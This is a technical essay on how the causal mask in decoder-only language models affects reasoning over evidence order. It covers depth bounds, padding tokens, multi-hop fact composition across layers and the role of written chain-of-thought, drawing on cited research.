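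Repeating the prompt may help newer text models little on simple tasks, because their accuracy already varies little with the position of the evidence. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed one relevant document at five different positions among 20 and tested 500 English questions at each position. With extended reasoning switched off, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 points for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B. The two smaller gaps could be partly chance, since each is the difference between the highest and lowest of five scores. Questions that need several documents would be a better test of repetition in these models, because answering them depends more on attention between documents.

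## Can later layers or later tokens make up for what the first tokens could not see?

A decoder-only model cannot revise an early token's hidden state when later evidence arrives, however many layers it has. But it can work out at a later position what the early token meant. That can be enough for a correct answer, although it uses attention and layers at later positions that are also needed for other computation.

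### Following the evidence through the layers

Suppose the prompt is "The sensor read 40. The sensor reports Fahrenheit. Was it a hot day?", or the same text with the first two sentences swapped. The table shows one simple way a model could answer each version.

| | Unit first | Reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | "40" attends to "Fahrenheit" and comes to represent about 4 °C | "Fahrenheit" attends to "40" and comes to represent about 4 °C |
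| Layer 2 | the answer position takes "cold" from "40" | the answer position takes "cold" from "Fahrenheit" |
| Final state of "40" | about 4 °C | 40, unit unknown |

Both versions need two layers. The mask only determines where the conversion takes place. The model must have learned to convert at the number when the unit comes first, and at the unit when the number comes first.

We can extend the example with the rule "The heating comes on below 10 °C" and the question of whether the heating is on. If the order is unit, reading, rule, the conversion happens at "40" in layer 1, the comparison happens at the rule's tokens in layer 2, and the answer position collects the result in layer 3. If the order is rule, reading, unit, the conversion can't happen before "Fahrenheit". Three layers are still enough, because that position can convert in layer 1 and compare in layer 2, but both steps now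 happen at one token. The difference grows with ten readings. Each can be converted at its own position if the unit comes first, but if the unit comes last, all ten conversions must happen at "Fahrenheit" and the tokens after it, whose hidden states each have a fixed size.

However, the model can sometimes start solving a backward-ordered problem before it reaches the last equation. In "c = b + 2, b = a + 3, a = 1", the tokens of the second equation can attend to the first, so the model can form c = a + 5 before it reaches a = 1.

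For some tasks the mask provably costs depth. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) constructs a problem that is hard for masked models but that an unmasked encoder can solve with exponentially fewer layers. It also proves that applying $L$ functions in sequence is exponentially harder for a decoder with $L$ layers than for one with $L+1$. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), the proof rules out an $L$-layer model when

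$$H \cdot d \cdot p \;\le\; n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ the size of each head, $p$ the number of bits of precision and $n$ the prompt length. With one layer and a million tokens, the right side is about 2.4. The left side is about 12,000 even for the smallest GPT-2 at 16-bit precision. The theorem therefore describes how difficulty grows in the limit and excludes no model in use.

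### Restoring a shuffled sequence

*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, by Alur, Hays and colleagues, shows what a masked model cannot do at any depth. The model receives a shuffled sequence together with instructions for undoing the shuffle, and has to restore the original order somewhere in its hidden states. If the rows of a matrix $Y$ are the original items and the permutation matrix $P$ shuffles them, the input is $P$ followed by $PY$, and the target is

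$$Y = P^{\top}(PY).$$

$P$ specifies the right order, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Still, for any number of layers, any weights and any shuffle that moves at least one item, there is a sequence that the model fails to restore.

Suppose the instructions occupy positions 1 to 3 and three shuffled items occupy positions 4 to 6. Restoring the original order takes three consecutive positions, so the restored sequence must start at position 4 or earlier. If the original order was A, B, C and the shuffled order is B, A, C, then A is at position 5, and position 4 cannot attend to it at any layer. Every shuffle creates this problem because it moves at least one item later than its original place.

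Without the mask, two layers can put the items in the instructed order. In the first layer, each item's position copies the instruction for that item, such as "A belongs first". In the second, position 1 attends to the item labelled "first" and copies it, position 2 does the same for "second", and so on.

A masked model can use the same method if the prompt ends with blank *scratch tokens*. With three of them at positions 7 to 9, position 7 can attend to every item and fetch A. Two masked layers can then do a task that no number of layers could do without the scratch tokens. These tokens contain no information and only provide positions that come after all the evidence.

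Alur and colleagues also trained two-layer models on sequences of ten items. The mean squared error stayed at about 2.5, the level of random guessing, with the causal mask, but fell to about 0.00015 without it. They also give weights that work when the model has scratch tokens, but they don't report a trained model that learned such weights.

The model in the theorem has no feed-forward blocks, but adding them would not help, since they act on each position separately. The input format does more to limit how well the theorem applies to real evidence. Each item in the theorem is a single vector and the instructions come as a separate matrix, whereas real evidence consists of sentences, and nobody has specified their best order.

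The theorem's most important limit is that it requires the model to restore the whole sequence in place, within the prompt. If a user asks for a sorted list, the model writes the list after the prompt, where each new token can attend to every item. Many questions also need only a summary of the evidence, such as the running counts that Chlon and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B. Alur and colleagues chose the task because a model that first put its evidence into a standard order would give the same answer whatever order the evidence arrived in. But a model can also do this by averaging the raw items without sorting them.

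### How much can blank tokens recover?

With enough blank tokens, a masked model can recover everything an unmasked one computes. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a masked model with $\ell$ layers and $\ell n$ blank tokens after the prompt can reproduce all $n$ final outputs of an unmasked model that has the same number of layers and reads $n$ tokens.

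The construction divides the blank tokens into $\ell$ blocks of $n$ tokens. In layer 1, the first block attends to the prompt and computes what the unmasked model's first layer would produce. In layer 2, the second block attends to the first, and so on for the remaining layers. Each block comes after its inputs, so the mask never hides them.

Removing the effect of the mask this way takes a lot of computation. A 1,000-token prompt in a 32-layer model would need 32,000 blank tokens, which would increase the attention computation about a thousandfold. Repeating the prompt once adds only 1,000 tokens.

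The proof also assumes an idealised form of attention in which each token attends only to the highest-scoring tokens. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that padded models have the same overall power with ordinary softmax attention, and that numeric precision and depth are the main limits. Training may not find such weights, however. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the results of practical attempts at padding as mixed, and Leviathan and colleagues found that adding rows of full stops to prompts did not raise accuracy.

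Blank tokens are also limited in theory, because the model processes them all at the same time, which adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that padded models of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that take majority votes. Following links through a network of any size is probably outside this class. A padded model could do it if it repeated a block of its layers a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the prompt length.

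### Where trained models combine facts

Researchers have used multi-step questions to look for late computation in trained models. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model needs the words in reverse order. The token "spouse" cannot attend to "Imagine", and the model must reach "Imagine" to identify John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. The facts in these studies come from training rather than from the prompt, so the results concern where models carry out successive steps, not how they weigh evidence.

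Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read hidden states by inserting them into a different prompt that led the model to describe the entity each state represented. In questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate entity first became readable at the end of the inner phrase ("the performer of Imagine") around layer 8 of 40, on average, and the final answer at the last token around layer 17. The method found the intermediate entity in only 49 per cent of these cases, so this sequence is well supported for some questions and unconfirmed for others.

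They then examined questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. They hypothesized that the second step starts too late. If the model identifies Lennon in the middle layers, the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact about his wife. To test this, they used *back-patching*, which copies a token's hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and continues the computation. The copied state passes through some layers a second time, without any new information or weights.

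Depending on the model and the token, back-patching corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures. These figures count a question as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some of the successes may be luck, and a user wouldn't know in advance which pair to choose. Biran and colleagues say that it is not a practical method. Still, because the model already had both facts, the result suggests that some of these failures came from a lack of suitable layers after the first step.

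Small models trained on longer questions show a clearer sequence of steps across layers. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented people and relations in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" extended to four steps. Probes recovered all the intermediate people from the hidden state of the last token, but had low accuracy at the other tokens. Activation patching at the last token showed that the model used these people in order. Changing the first person had its main effect in layer 1, changing the second in layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones in deeper layers.

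On the larger of two datasets, learning to answer three-step questions took 10 times as many training questions as learning to answer two-step ones, and four-step questions took 100 times as many. When training started with easier questions, the four-step figure fell to 5 times as many.

Yao and colleagues also prove that the required depth can grow with the number of steps $k$, and their proof relies on the mask. The relation words come before the name, so their hidden states contain nothing about Jennifer. All the work that depends on her must happen at the few tokens from her name onwards. Those tokens can take in only a limited amount of information from the relation words at each layer, which gives

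$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH},$$

where $d$ is now the full size of a hidden state. The proof assumes that the attention weights do not depend on which person the question names, and it holds for some sets of relations, not all. It would not apply if the question named Jennifer first, because each relation word could then attend to her name and carry out a step at its own position. The bound is also extremely loose. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16-bit precision, it requires more than one layer only when a question has over a million steps.

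Ordinary pretrained models don't always work through the steps in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Biran and colleagues' readout method to questions with up to four steps. The table shows the average layer at which an entity first became readable in Llama 3 8B, for questions the model answered correctly.

| Steps in the question | First intermediate entity, at the subject token | Final answer, at the last token |
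|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

For two-step questions, the intermediate entity appears well before the answer, as in the earlier work. For four-step questions, the answer appears first, which a strict step-by-step process cannot explain. The effect was weaker in GPT-J, where the first intermediate entity became readable around layer 5.4 and the answer to four-step questions around layer 9.5.

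Liu and colleagues suggest that the model forms an early guess at the answer from the words of the question, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the relevant knowledge. An entity that can be read from the hidden states may not affect the output, so they also disrupted hidden states to see what changed. Disrupting the early layers at the last few tokens had a strong effect in GPT-J and a much smaller one in Llama 3, so the guess seems to matter more in GPT-J, the weaker model. The causal mask keeps the guess from influencing earlier tokens, so it can bias the final choice but cannot help the model encode the question.

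### When the facts are in the prompt

Combining facts from the prompt is closer to the problem of evidence order, and models can fail at it even when only two steps are needed. Guo, Zhu and colleagues gave models arguments like "Socrates is human. All humans are mortal." in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025). When distracting premises were added, the models tended to guess at random. A three-layer transformer trained on the same kind of task also guessed at first, but then abruptly reached 100 per cent accuracy, so a lack of layers can't explain why much deeper models failed.

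Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) varied the order of premises in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 to answer chains of equations such as "a = 1 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = b + 5" without writing out any steps. When every chain in training was in forward order, the model solved all new problems of up to five steps, 99 per cent of those with six and nearly 90 per cent of those with seven.

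Activation patching showed that the model computed each result at the end of its equation, then used that result in deeper layers when processing the next equation. When the researchers stopped tokens from attending beyond their own equation, the model could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once tokens could also attend to the previous equation. Forward order lets the model spread the computation across the prompt.

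Training on shuffled equations gave a much worse result. On five-step problems, accuracy was 43 per cent in forward order, 38 per cent in reverse and 37 per cent in random order. Accuracy depended on how many equations in the problem subtracted a variable, as in "b = 3 − a".

| Steps | Equations that subtract a variable | Forward | Reverse | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
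| 3 | 1 | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 2 | 35% | 15% | 26% |
| 5 | 0 | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 10% | 9% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a shortcut of adding up all the numbers with the signs in front of them, which works for "b = a − 3" but not for "b = 3 − a". A sum is the same in any order, so the shortcut made the model fairly insensitive to premise order without making it good at the task. When the shortcut failed, forward order tended to have a larger advantage. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so some of the gaps of about ten points could be due to chance.

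Four large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed the same weakness when they had to answer three-step problems immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 30 per cent as more equations subtracted a variable, while premise order had much less effect. Stable answers across premise orders therefore do not prove that a model has worked out at later positions what its earlier tokens could not represent.

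We also can't tell from these results whether reversed premises need more layers, because the main experiments used 12 layers for every order. A suitable test would be to train models of different depths on each order separately and find the smallest depth at which a model solves the problems in that order.

### What writing out the reasoning adds

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can put the missing interpretation into the text. If the prompt gives a temperature reading before its unit, the model can write "40 °F is about 4 °C" before it answers. The tokens of this sentence come after both the reading and the unit, so they can attend to both. The "4" then becomes an input token, which all later tokens can use from the first layer.

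An extra layer adds only one step at each existing position, so a 32-layer model goes from 32 steps to 33. If the model instead writes 100 tokens, each token can depend on the one before it, and the longest possible sequence of steps grows to about 3,200. Each new token also passes through the early layers again. If the fact about Lennon's wife is available only in those layers, writing "John Lennon" lets the model look it up, much as back-patching did artificially. Biran and colleagues expect chain of thought to be far more effective than back-patching for answering such questions.

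Theory supports this distinction between writing tokens and merely having more positions. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any Boolean circuit of size $T$ if it writes $T$ tokens. Blank tokens can't do this if, as most researchers believe, some of the problems these circuits solve are outside TC⁰. Writing tokens takes longer than adding blank ones, because the model must finish each written token before it starts the next.

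Generating more tokens does not guarantee a better answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports that written reasoning lowered one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 28.7 points.

Written reasoning can also carry the effect of evidence order forward. The model generates its first sentence from hidden states that depend on the order of the prompt. If it begins with "It was 40 degrees, so the day was hot", that mistake becomes input for everything that follows. The model can correct itself later, but subsequent tokens can attend to the mistake as well as the correction. The older models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote out complete proofs and still did worse when the premises were out of order. In Ok and Lee's experiments with Gemini 3 Flash, step-by-step reasoning removed most but not all of the gap between context-first and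 context-last prompts.

Evidence on current reasoning models is encouraging but limited. The two frontier models in the EDB-Bio position test were barely sensitive to position, but there are no results for them without reasoning, so we can't tell how much reasoning contributed. The Qwen3 results are more informative because they cover both modes, and they show a smaller shift with reasoning. A harder test would use items that depend on one another, like the reading and its unit, and check whether the model restates the early item correctly after the later one appears.
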